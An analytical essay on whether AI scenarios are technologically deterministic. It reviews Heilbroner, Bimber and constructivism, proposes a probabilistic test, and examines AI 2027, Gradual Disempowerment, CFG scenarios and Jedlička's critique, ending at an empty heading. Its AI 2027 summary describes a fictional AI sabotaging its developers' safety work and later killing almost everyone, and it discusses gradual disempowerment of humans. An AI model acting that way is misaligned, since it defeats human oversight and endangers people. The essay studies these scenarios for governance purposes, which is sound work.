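# Technological determinism as an objection to AI scenarios, and how adoption, ownership and public choice shape outcomes

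## What technological determinism means

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, that it determines how society turns out, or both. Critics often object that scenarios of advanced AI, which are detailed stories of how the future could go, are deterministic because in them, social outcomes follow directly from growth in capability (what an AI system can do when tested), as though owners, voters and courts had no say. One reply is that capability leaves most of the outcome open and that institutions determine the rest. Institutions here are the laws, property rules, organisations and settled practices that govern who may do what and who benefits.

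The argument is much older than AI. It usually starts from Karl Marx's claim that the hand-mill brings feudal lords and the steam-mill brings industrial capitalists. People have since defended and attacked many different readings of that claim, so it helps to distinguish them first.

### Two theses

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) splits Marx's line into two questions: why technology evolves in the order it does, and how a given technology shapes the social relations around it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) name the two answers in *Introductory essay*, which opens a collection on the social shaping of technology. Determinism as a theory of technology holds that technology changes by its own logic, or in step with science, and acts on society from outside. Determinism as a theory of society holds that technology, whatever its origin, determines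 how people live together.

A person can hold either without the other. MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves accept a mild form of the theory of society and reject the theory of technology. They borrow an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner: a country that builds its energy supply around plutonium may come under pressure for more state surveillance, because somebody could steal the stuff. Nothing in that argument requires that the country had to choose plutonium. (By 1999 the prediction had not come true, as they point out, but they think the form of the argument deserves attention anyway.)

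Heilbroner held the opposite combination of views, at least about politics. He believed that technology advances in a fixed order, so the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, on "one and only one grand avenue of advance". But he also noticed that the Soviet Union called itself socialist while its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. He concluded that nobody could say whether the computer would lead to a society run by capitalists or by commissars.

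In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Feenberg draws much the same line and also separates two claims within the theory of technology. The first is that technology moves from lower to higher levels of development. The second, which is far stronger, is that it passes through a single sequence of necessary stages. The first can be true without the second, since engines, for example, can improve even if there was more than one way to improve them.

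### The main versions

Heilbroner's case for a fixed sequence of inventions rests on three observations. Inventors often hit on the same thing at about the same time. Technology makes few leaps, so nobody tried to get power out of the atom in 1700. And many scientists, he thought, would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He explained the sequence by two constraints, what people know in a given age and what their workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine of sorts in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, which requires a metal-working trade. Watt and Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

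Heilbroner claimed only to have made the idea plausible, which seems about right. The evidence from simultaneous invention is shaky, since MacKenzie and Wajcman cite historical work in which supposedly identical inventions turned out to differ in important ways. The logic also has a gap. Prerequisites explain why nuclear power could not precede machine tools, but not why it had to be developed once they existed, or why nothing else could have been developed instead. Some inventions must wait for others, but that constraint is compatible with many different histories. Heilbroner partly concedes this with his own example. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed in both countries because they lacked government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them and labour was expensive.

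Other writers, mostly between the 1960s and the 1980s, described technology as having something closer to a will. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, wrote that people do make choices, but under such pressure to choose what is functional that *la technique* has already determined the answer. Winner wrote of autonomous technology, and Lewis Mumford of "the Machine". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on determinism and later led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, recalled in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the next generation of scholars found these abstractions useless. In his account, anyone who looks closely at a historical decision finds people with interests and ideas, not a Machine. It is hard to say how literally Ellul and the others meant their claims. Buzzoni (2020), in *Is Technology an Autonomous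 Process?*, finds passages in Ellul, Heilbroner, the economist Thorstein Veblen and others that come close to the pure doctrine, but adds that nearly all of them conceded that society has some influence.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber tried to settle what deserves the name at all. A theory of technological determinism, on his account, has to be deterministic, and it has to be technological. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, sets out how Bimber then tested three readings against those two requirements:

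- On the law-like reading (Bimber's word is "nomological"), the state of technology together with the laws of nature leaves only one possible course of social change. A country adopts the railway; the railway needs telegraphs, steel plants, a pool of labour, insurers and banks; and the rest of the social order follows. This reading meets both requirements.
- On the normative reading, people let norms of efficiency and productivity take the place of political argument about means and ends, so that technology seems to run by itself. Bimber rejects this as not technological. The norms are social, and a society could drop them if everyone agreed to.
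- On the unintended-consequences reading, technology shapes society through side effects that nobody foresaw. Bimber rejects this as not deterministic, because failing to foresee results is a feature of human action in general.

The remaining reading of technological determinism is so strong that hardly anyone holds it. MacIntyre suspects it is a straw man. Buzzoni's best candidate for someone who fully holds it is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, but even he allowed for one free act, revolution.

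Bimber's strict definition excludes the normative reading only because that reading places the cause in people's standards. Yet what the reading describes could well happen in firms and ministries. Excluding it from the definition does little to reassure someone who fears that the pursuit of efficiency will settle how societies use AI.

Dafoe, who published a paper on determinism in 2015, includes a wide range of claims under the term. In the 80,000 Hours interview he starts with "technological politics", the idea that people build their political aims into things. Planners laid out the straight boulevards of Paris partly so that cavalry could reach a riot, and Robert Moses allegedly built bridges in New York too low for buses, which kept people without cars away from the beach. Dafoe adds technological momentum, the idea that a system has inertia once it is built. He also includes unintended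 consequences, which Bimber excluded, and long-run historical trends, such as the growth in the energy that civilisations use. He explains these trends by military and economic competition (discussed in a later section). These claims differ a lot in strength. Technological politics is barely determinism at all, since the bridges, if the story about Moses is true, had their effect because he chose to build them low.

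### The bicycle, and a word for other people

Social constructivism is the opposing view that people's interests, meanings and decisions shape which technologies get built and what they become. Its best-known example is the early bicycle, as described by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker and retold by Feenberg. Two designs coexisted for years, and neither was a stage in the development of the other. Sportsmen wanted speed, which at the time required a big front wheel that also made the bicycle unstable. Other riders wanted transport and preferred the "safety", which had wheels of equal size and was duller to ride. The word "bicycle" therefore covered solutions to two different problems, an ambiguity that Pinch and Bijker call interpretative flexibility. The high-wheeler came to look like a clumsy first attempt that better engineering corrected only after the safety had won and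 all later improvements had gone to it.

Feenberg draws two lessons from work of this kind. Engineering usually leaves more than one workable solution, so people with a stake choose among them, and the definition of the problem often changes while they are solving it. Both lessons seem right, and they seriously weaken the idea that technology develops in a single sequence. But the bicycle's history doesn't settle whether the outcome could have been different. The safety bicycle did win, and a determinist can say that a cheap, stable machine was always going to find more buyers than a fast, dangerous one.

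Constructivism won the argument in universities, or at least its vocabulary became standard there. When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in constructivist research, he heard that determinism was a "critic's term" and that nobody serious held the view. Scholars do use the word that way, but the view is common outside universities. MacKenzie and Wajcman call it the dominant account of technology in the mass media, and Feenberg finds it commonplace in business and government. Many people seem to assume determinism, but few profess it, and people use the label to describe others. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), danah boyd, who studies technology and society, argues that predicting social media will destroy democracy is just as deterministic as predicting it will connect the world, but that pessimists are rarely called determinists.

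In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says the two camps were mostly looking at different scales. Researchers who study single decisions up close tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that no one in particular chose. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon long before anyone can explain why. Colleagues who study wind and thrown stones object that this person has no mechanism, which is true, but the pattern is still real.

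### Neighbouring ideas

Several other ideas travel under the same name, and most of the confusion comes from them.

Philosophers use "determinism" for the thesis that every event has sufficient causes. Technological determinism does not follow from that thesis, because votes can have sufficient causes and still help determine who owns a power grid. Nor does it require the thesis, because technology could determine how people live even if physics were entirely probabilistic, as MacIntyre takes it to be.

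Predictability is also distinct from technological determinism. Anyone can predict the date of the next election in a country with fixed terms, because a stable law sets it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, is a harder case. If chip-makers invest to keep pace with it, their expectations produce at least part of the regularity, and by Bimber's criteria a self-fulfilling prophecy does not count as technological determinism. Conversely, Heilbroner believed that technology develops in a fixed sequence but denied that anyone could draw up a timetable of future discoveries.

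Technological change can also be out of anyone's control without being inevitable. MacIntyre defends the thesis, which he calls inexorability, that technology changes by a process like natural selection. Nobody steers this process, and it may take different courses in different societies, whereas an inevitable process could take only one.

A fatalist believes the result will come whatever anyone does, while a determinist normally thinks it will come through what people do. *Technological inevitability* (2008) sets out the reasoning: a new technology opens up ways of producing something people value, some of them notice and invest, some attempts fail and others succeed, and over time people exploit the technology to the full. On this account, the result depends on people choosing to invest. People can also believe in strong technological pressure without giving up. Heilbroner ended his essay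 by saying that the problem would stay with us until there was far more public control over technology than existed in 1967. MacKenzie and Wajcman worry that believing in determinism makes people passive, so that they ask how to adapt to a technology and never how to shape it. They could be right about this effect even where determinism is true.

### A test

For boyd, determinism means "if x, then y", and rejecting it does not mean believing that anything could happen. A new technology makes some futures more likely and others less, so it seems natural to state determinism in terms of probabilities too.

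Let O be a social outcome, C a level of capability and I a set of institutions. Write P(O | C, I) for the probability of the outcome when the capability exists and those institutions are in force. Then:

*Capability C determines outcome O if P(O | C, I) is nearly the same for every feasible set of institutions I.*

An AI capability determines an outcome if, with the machines unchanged, the outcome would be equally likely under any laws, owners and organisations the society could realistically have. The outcome must also be less likely without the capability. Otherwise AI would count as determining events it doesn't affect, such as the sunrise. If the probability is 0.5 under all institutions, the capability has fixed only the odds, not whether the outcome happens.

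Technological determinism is a matter of degree. The gap between the highest and lowest values of P(O | C, I) ranges from 0, where institutions make no difference, to 1, where the outcome depends entirely on them. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin also treat technological and social determinism as the ends of a continuum.

The answer also depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country which licenses private power companies has a 0.85 chance of a privately owned grid and a 0.10 chance of a public one, and that these chances are reversed in a country which favours public ownership. The probability that private firms own the grid differs by 0.75 between the two countries, but the probability that electricity spreads, under either kind of ownership, is 0.95 in both. Both descriptions are accurate, so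 two people can argue for a long time about whether electricity was "determined" when they have different outcomes in mind. Heilbroner recognised this in 1967, when he wrote that the computer might bring the capitalist or the commissar, but thought it would surely bring the technician and the bureaucrat.

The historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup created feudalism because it made mounted shock combat possible and only a society reorganised around landed warriors could support such fighting. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so the same device had different effects under different social conditions.

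The test depends most on what counts as "feasible", and people with something to lose will argue about that. When the British Parliament debated the Factory Bill of 1844, Sir J. Graham warned that a shorter working day for women and children would be "fatal" against foreign competition. In effect, he was claiming that a regulated factory was not feasible. The regulators eventually got their way. According to Feenberg, factory work then grew more intense, and children became pupils who later entered the labour market with skills that designers of machinery soon took for granted. One case does not prove that every such warning is false, and some alternatives really are infeasible.

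There is a further complication, and much of the dispute about AI turns on it. New technology may change which institutions a society ends up with. *technological inevitability* includes this in its chain of reasoning: a technology will often both require and force new institutions that permit its full use. In the notation, the overall chance of an outcome is a weighted average,

P(O | C) = Σ P(O | C, I) × P(I | C),

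with the sum running over the possible sets of institutions. The first factor can vary enormously from one set to another, which is what the reply to the determinist asserts. But if the capability makes one set of institutions nearly certain, P(I | C) is close to 1 for that set and the outcome follows from the capability anyway. Showing that institutions matter is therefore only half of an answer to the determinist. The other half is to show that more than one set of them could survive once the capability exists.

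## How AI scenarios are built and where choices enter them

A scenario of advanced AI usually combines assumptions about how fast capability grows with a story about how companies, governments and the public respond. A juncture is a point where a decision or event could change the course of that story. To judge how much institutions can affect the outcome of a scenario, a reader needs to find its junctures, identify who decides at each, and ask how much the ending depends on that decision. It also helps to know whether the scenario is meant as a forecast, because evidence that would refute a forecast may not count against other kinds of scenario.

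### What would count against a scenario

A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is. A definite forecast is wrong if events turn out otherwise. When a forecaster gives only a probability, a single miss proves little, and a fair test needs many forecasts.

A conditional scenario describes what would follow if a given condition were met. For example, someone might argue that if AI systems take over AI research, governments will have only months to react. This argument isn't refuted if people keep doing the research themselves, but it fails if AI takes over the research and governments still have plenty of time, or if someone shows that a step in the reasoning doesn't follow.

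A set of contrasting scenarios is a much weaker claim than a single forecast. It is roughly the claim that the set covers the futures worth preparing for. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an introduction to these methods for people who work on existential risk, recommends judging a strategy across several plausible futures instead of betting on one. A set of five scenarios isn't refuted because four of them didn't happen. Better objections are that events fell outside all five, or that the scenarios vary things that make little difference and hold fixed something that makes a lot.

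### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), mixes these claims. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The team calls the scenario its best guess and aims for predictive accuracy, which makes it a forecast, but also says it depicts one of many possible futures. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later.

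Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its estimates for late 2027 are conditional on a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply, arriving in March of that year. Even if it did, the team thought the remaining steps could go about five times slower or faster. They wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

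"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI system to help build the next. It measures the speed-up with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of algorithmic research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. Agent-1 reaches 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 reaches 3 in January 2027. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, raises the multiplier only to 4 at first, because research also needs experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. By September, Agent-4 has raised it to 50, or about a year of algorithmic progress every week. But Agent-4's training has rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work.

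People make the following decisions along the way:

| When | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's leaders | Concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research |
| Mid-2026 | China's General Secretary | Pool the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Keep Agent-2 for internal use |
| February 2027 | The US President, advised by technology executives | Leave OpenBrain in private hands, with stricter security |
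| February 2027 | Chinese Communist Party leaders | Steal Agent-2 |
| July 2027 | The US President | Back OpenBrain when its rivals ask for rules to slow it |
| August 2027 | US officials | Let Chinese approaches about arms control lapse |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Keep running Agent-4 despite the safety team's warning |
| October 2027 | A joint committee of company and government representatives | Continue using Agent-4, or slow down |

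Very few people appear in the middle column. Congress sends subpoenas, allied governments demand a pause and 10,000 people protest in Washington, but none of them makes any of the decisions. The main exception is an employee who leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, setting off the backlash that leads the White House to create the committee.

*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI called Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The President later rejects a pause treaty that China offers with large concessions, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against using Agent-4, partly because of public pressure. The company shuts it down and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Two members changing sides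 would reverse either vote, so the outcome at that point depends heavily on choice.

Besides the vote, the good ending requires researchers to learn within months how to give AI the goals they intend, and the authors call their technical assumptions here optimistic. Whichever way the committee votes, both countries build robot factories in special economic zones, AI takes over most jobs, and the two governments agree to install a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. After the slowdown, a small committee of executives and officials controls the most powerful AI in the world, and the authors leave open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

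They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible, and then looked for a more hopeful branch from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending. In early 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind. It also revisits the assumption that OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's real goals and shuts it down. The closer competition matters a great deal for who decides, since one company's oversight committee has much less power to slow AI down if two others can overtake it within weeks.

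### How the forecast has done

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

One disputed item is uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who develop it. The AI Futures Project told readers that *AI 2027* had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because the evaluation organisation METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. The project's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Some of the shortfall therefore reflects a corrected starting point rather than slow progress, so the grade is arguably too harsh.

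If progress ran at the graded 65% of the scenario's pace from April 2025 onwards, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and the committee's vote would move from October 2027 to about February 2029. That ratio may well not hold, since progress in the scenario feeds on itself. A new American president takes office in January 2029, so a different administration would be in charge at the time of the vote. Governments would also have more time to pass laws or prepare a treaty. A delay can therefore change who decides and what powers they have, even if the technology arrives as described.

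The grade provides little evidence about the political half of the scenario. Nearly all the decisions in the table fall after 2025, and the speed of progress on benchmarks is no evidence of how a committee would vote. Slow progress doesn't refute the scenario's conditional claims either. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2029 and a government then easily put the leading company under effective public control, that would be much stronger evidence against the later chapters than a missed date.

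### Losing influence without a decisive vote

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, proposes that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each. The paper has no scene like the committee's vote, and its hypothesis doesn't require an AI system to seize power or capability to jump.

The argument starts from two reasons these systems serve people. People partly steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human participation, which gives people influence even when nobody sets out to use it. For example, a firm that treats its staff badly enough loses them.

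In the economy, firms replace workers as AI becomes cheaper and better, and competitors that hold back lose business. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, so ordinary people have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, AI produces more of the stories, news and arguments, and becomes a companion to some people. Ideas can then spread and change with less human judgement. In the state, AI takes over work done by officials and soldiers, and more tax revenue comes from AI, so governments may need their citizens less. A later section discusses this last claim.

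If people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, they can lose influence over the other two faster. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour its wider use, and those laws let employers replace workers faster. Workers who have lost their income have less money to support political campaigns. AI-produced culture may make all this seem normal. A society can usually use one of these systems to correct another, as when a state regulates a market, but that becomes harder if people are losing influence over all of them at once.

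The paper's proposed remedies are mostly institutional. They include measuring how much of the economy and of public decision-making AI has taken over, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to support people, making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and researching how to keep whole societies responsive to people. The paper argues that making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough, because the owner may be a firm under the same competitive pressure as every other firm.

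In this scenario, choices enter through thousands of small decisions to adopt AI. If one insurer keeps its human claims staff, another will probably automate and take its customers, so a single refusal changes little, but a rule that binds all insurers could change a lot. The scenario therefore looks more deterministic than *AI 2027* to readers who follow one firm's decision, and less deterministic to those who think parliaments can still pass such rules. Its claims are also purely conditional. Evidence against them would be a country where AI could do most jobs, but wages kept their share of national income and voters kept their influence over policy.

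### Ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers. It has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated AI research makes capability grow fast or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

A longer list of variables lies behind them. In its account of the method, CFG describes starting with 25 factors and keeping nine, each turned into a yes-or-no question:

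- Four concern technology: whether AI agents can do ordinary office tasks, whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers can keep AI to their own goals once it is too advanced for people to check.
- Three concern the field of developers: whether the American lead over China is under a year, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, and whether anybody can download a very large model.
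- Two concern governments: whether the United States and China have both launched huge projects to beat each other, and whether at least 20 countries, including those two and the EU, have agreed on binding limits.

Nine such questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, it dropped every case of an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority without such automation. It also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers. CFG doesn't consider those futures unlikely, so the share of scenarios that end badly doesn't show how likely a bad ending is. CFG states that the scenarios are not predictive.

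The "Plateau" scenario branches into two endings after AI progress slows and a company called FrontierAI stakes its future on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people get time to adapt to useful but limited tools. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and governments decline to restrict it. By December 2027 a research collective has removed that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

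The two endings diverge on whether a risky engineering effort succeeds, which nobody in the scenario chooses. Human decisions come afterwards. For instance, European governments hold back from regulating because open models let them use AI in public services while protecting sensitive data. Because the endings start from different technology, comparing them does not show which policies are good or bad.

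CFG also classifies wide use of AI and job loss as "downstream", meaning that they follow largely from factors such as capability, competition among developers and how well the safeguards work. This keeps the list of core variables short, but it also means that the method does not vary adoption independently, so the core variables cannot distinguish two countries that have the same AI but different labour laws. They also cannot distinguish forms of ownership, because the answer to the question about a clear front-runner is "yes" whether the leader is a private company, a government or an international consortium. Testing whether such institutions matter would require holding the technology fixed and varying the institutions, as the test in the previous section requires.

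### Unlikely stories, likely endings

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong in its details. Suppose a story has five junctures and an 80% chance of going the way its authors describe at each, given that it has followed their story up to that point. The chance that the whole story happens is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So even with favourable odds at every step, the exact story has a one-in-three chance. It is tempting to conclude that its ending is unlikely too. But some of the other paths may lead to the same place. If half of all departures do, the probability of the ending is

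0.33 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.66.

An unlikely path can therefore lead to a likely outcome. More generally, if *s* is the chance of the exact story and *r* is the chance that a departure still reaches the same ending, then

P(ending) = s + r(1 − s).

With *s* at 0.33, the ending has a 39% chance when *r* is 0.1 and a 93% chance when *r* is 0.9. Most of the disagreement about determinism is about *r*, and counting the steps in a story doesn't help settle it. Someone who expects competition to push every path towards the same result thinks *r* is high, while someone who expects that institutions can lead to a different result thinks it is low.

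The value of *r* also depends on how broadly one defines the ending. Many departures from *AI 2027* could still lead to an economy in which machines do most of the work, since both of its endings include one, but far fewer need lead to human extinction. *r* can also differ between junctures, since a treaty in 2026 might change nearly everything that follows, while a vote in 2028 might come too late to change much. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, *r* is high for any single firm's refusal, because its competitors carry on without it.

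### Testing policies by writing the story

Scenarios can also help find faults in a plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy for advanced AI try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing.

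The proposal lists several faults that this can expose. A call for "democratic, multinational development" may turn out to be empty once its author has to describe who does what. A plan to retrain displaced workers may be based on past automation, when people could move into jobs that machines couldn't do. An AI that can learn the new jobs too would undermine that plan. A plan to beat China in the AI race may leave out what the winner does with its lead.

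While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before anyone builds a superhuman coder, the group realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match. The group could easily have missed this problem if it had written its plan as a list of principles.

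Scenario planning explores many futures, whereas scrutiny is meant to strengthen a particular plan. Passing scrutiny is only a minimum standard. The group compares it to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which weeds out bad bids but doesn't show that a bid should win. It also warns that writers may grow too attached to one story, since people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. To counter this, it suggests writing many scenarios with different starting conditions.

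The same group has moved from forecasting towards advocacy. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. It quoted Larsen, an *AI 2027* author, on the danger of the present course. The plan's supporters would have little reason to back it if they thought the race ending was inevitable.

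The equilibrium question is the most useful part of the method and the most open to objection. One reader of the proposal objected that leaders often act from ego or whim rather than in their country's interest. The group accepts that actors don't always pursue their interests well, but wants the story to include a reason when they don't, which seems fair.

A harder problem is that policies can change what is in an actor's interest. The proposal tests AI liability, the rule that developers must pay for harm their systems cause, by introducing it in *AI 2027* just as OpenBrain must decide whether to shut down Agent-4. With DeepCent two months behind, the threat of a lawsuit hardly matters, though the proposal allows that liability could have prevented some risky public releases. But a liability law passed in 2026 might have made investors and insurers more cautious long before that decision,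 and OpenBrain might have faced it with a less dangerous system, or never faced it. Taxes and ownership rules also work largely by changing incentives, so a writer who introduces them only at the final crisis will almost always find them useless.

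## The charge that AI scenarios are deterministic

People who call AI scenarios deterministic may be making any of three charges. The factual charge is that the scenarios get causation wrong, because laws, organisations and public reactions would change events more than the authors think. The methodological charge is that the authors leave social processes unspecified, so readers can't tell what the authors assume. The political charge is that talk of inevitability takes choices away from the public.

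These charges need different evidence, and each can be true without the others. For example, an author could describe social processes in detail and still get the causes wrong. A forecast could be accurate, and a company could still use it to resist regulation.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes both the factual and methodological charges against two scenarios of slow catastrophe. One is the gradual loss of human influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The other is an "accumulative" scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

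### Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a superintelligent system causing an abrupt catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a large effect.

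She uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to others. A small trading error, for example, can set off automated responses across a financial market. The effects may grow as they spread, and past some threshold the whole system may change abruptly. She applies systems analysis to the economy, politics and the military, which affect one another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake content has polluted public debate, criminals break into household devices, and democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have proposed a universal basic income, but companies resist the taxes that would pay for it, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on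 three continents. Markets crash and people riot. They trust one another and their governments too little to organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story does not require anyone to build a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh uses it to illustrate how a collapse could happen, and she gives the story no date or probability beyond its setting. She claims only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

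### Four premises and what the papers contain

Jedlička defines technological determinism broadly enough to include a weaker version, which allows that society affects technology but still gives priority to technical momentum. He also applies the term to a way of constructing scenarios, so authors can count as determinists because of what they chose to write about, even if they believe institutions matter a great deal. This makes the factual and methodological charges in his paper hard to separate.

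His case against the two scenarios rests on four premises:

- They contain only positive feedback, which reinforces the risk, and no negative feedback that would slow it.
- They treat the public as passive.
- They assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.
- They leave out social conflict.

He concludes that events are unlikely to follow the scenarios, and that the future could unfold in more ways than they allow for. Each of his four premises identifies something the papers cover in little depth, but none is accurate as he words it.

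Kasirzadeh includes negative feedback. She draws the growth of risk as a zigzag because she expects local recoveries, but she argues that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as damage accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to the objection that the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. They reply that such corrections can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it relieves the economic harm but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they read. These are reasons to think that negative feedback can fail, but they don't show that it will. For example, people with a guaranteed income might have more time to organise.

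Both papers include public resistance, although it usually fails. Kulveit and colleagues say people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They explain why boycotts, strikes, protests and revolution could each become less effective. Strikers have less leverage when their employer can use AI instead, and a government with advanced AI may be able to predict unrest and suppress it. Jedlička acknowledges the point about revolution but considers it peripheral to Kulveit and colleagues' paper. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it.

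He is right that nobody in either paper organises early enough to change how AI is used. The argument about automated police works only once a government has them, so a movement that wins its laws ten years earlier never has to face them. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička says whether the laws or the police would come first.

The premise about a uniform rollout is the least accurate. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the world has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technology and finance, and smaller countries must join one or risk isolation. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the possibility that some countries will give up some of the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence. They worry that the most powerful economies would then be the ones whose people have the least influence. Jedlička quotes their phrase "global and permanent" as evidence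 that they assume uniformity, but they use it to describe where the process could end.

He expects the European Union, with its labour protections and social security, to absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Both predictions seem plausible. The main disagreement is over whether such differences can last, which depends on how much a country loses to its competitors by being cautious.

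Kasirzadeh's story ends in riots and wars, so Jedlička is mistaken when he writes that she leaves out conflict between humans. But nobody in her story fights *about* AI. No union or party tries to stop a deployment, and no bloc forms to defend one. Her conflicts result from the breakdown and make it worse, whereas Jedlička is interested in conflicts that could change the course of events. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies lobbying and states competing, but say little about struggles between the people who gain from AI and those who lose.

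### The mechanisms he would add

Jedlička wants scenarios to include social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes through which people and institutions affect how a technology is adopted and what consequences it has.

One is interpretation. People act on what they believe, and their actions can have real effects even if the belief is false. He uses an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs that result from managers' bad decisions, the political reaction will be against AI.

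Beliefs can also mobilise people, which provokes others to mobilise against them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as employees and suppliers of AI companies, whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth. They are opposed by "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or control over their lives. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and to the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks resistance could be stronger this time because many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals who are better placed to organise.

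Institutions then make the same technology develop differently in different places, as in his comparison of Europe, China and the United States.

The remaining mechanisms are psychological. People become attached to companions that respond to them. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment in which Nozawa and colleagues placed robots designed to give warmth and touch in family homes. The robots couldn't speak, but within days children had bonded with them and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, can turn people against such companions. A person who grows up with an AI carer may defend such systems for life, or may rebel against one that watches and instructs. Jedlička expects both reactions, so both political camps would gain members.

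Some of these mechanisms would support the scenarios Jedlička criticises. Kulveit and colleagues already list AI companionship among the pressures that lead people to adopt AI, and a population attached to its companions would presumably be harder to mobilise against them. The methodological charge also applies to Jedlička's own proposal, because he doesn't say when attachment outweighs reactance or when protesters prevail over loyalists. He concedes that he has no systematic procedure for building scenarios and that later work would have to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive.

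### When leaving something out matters

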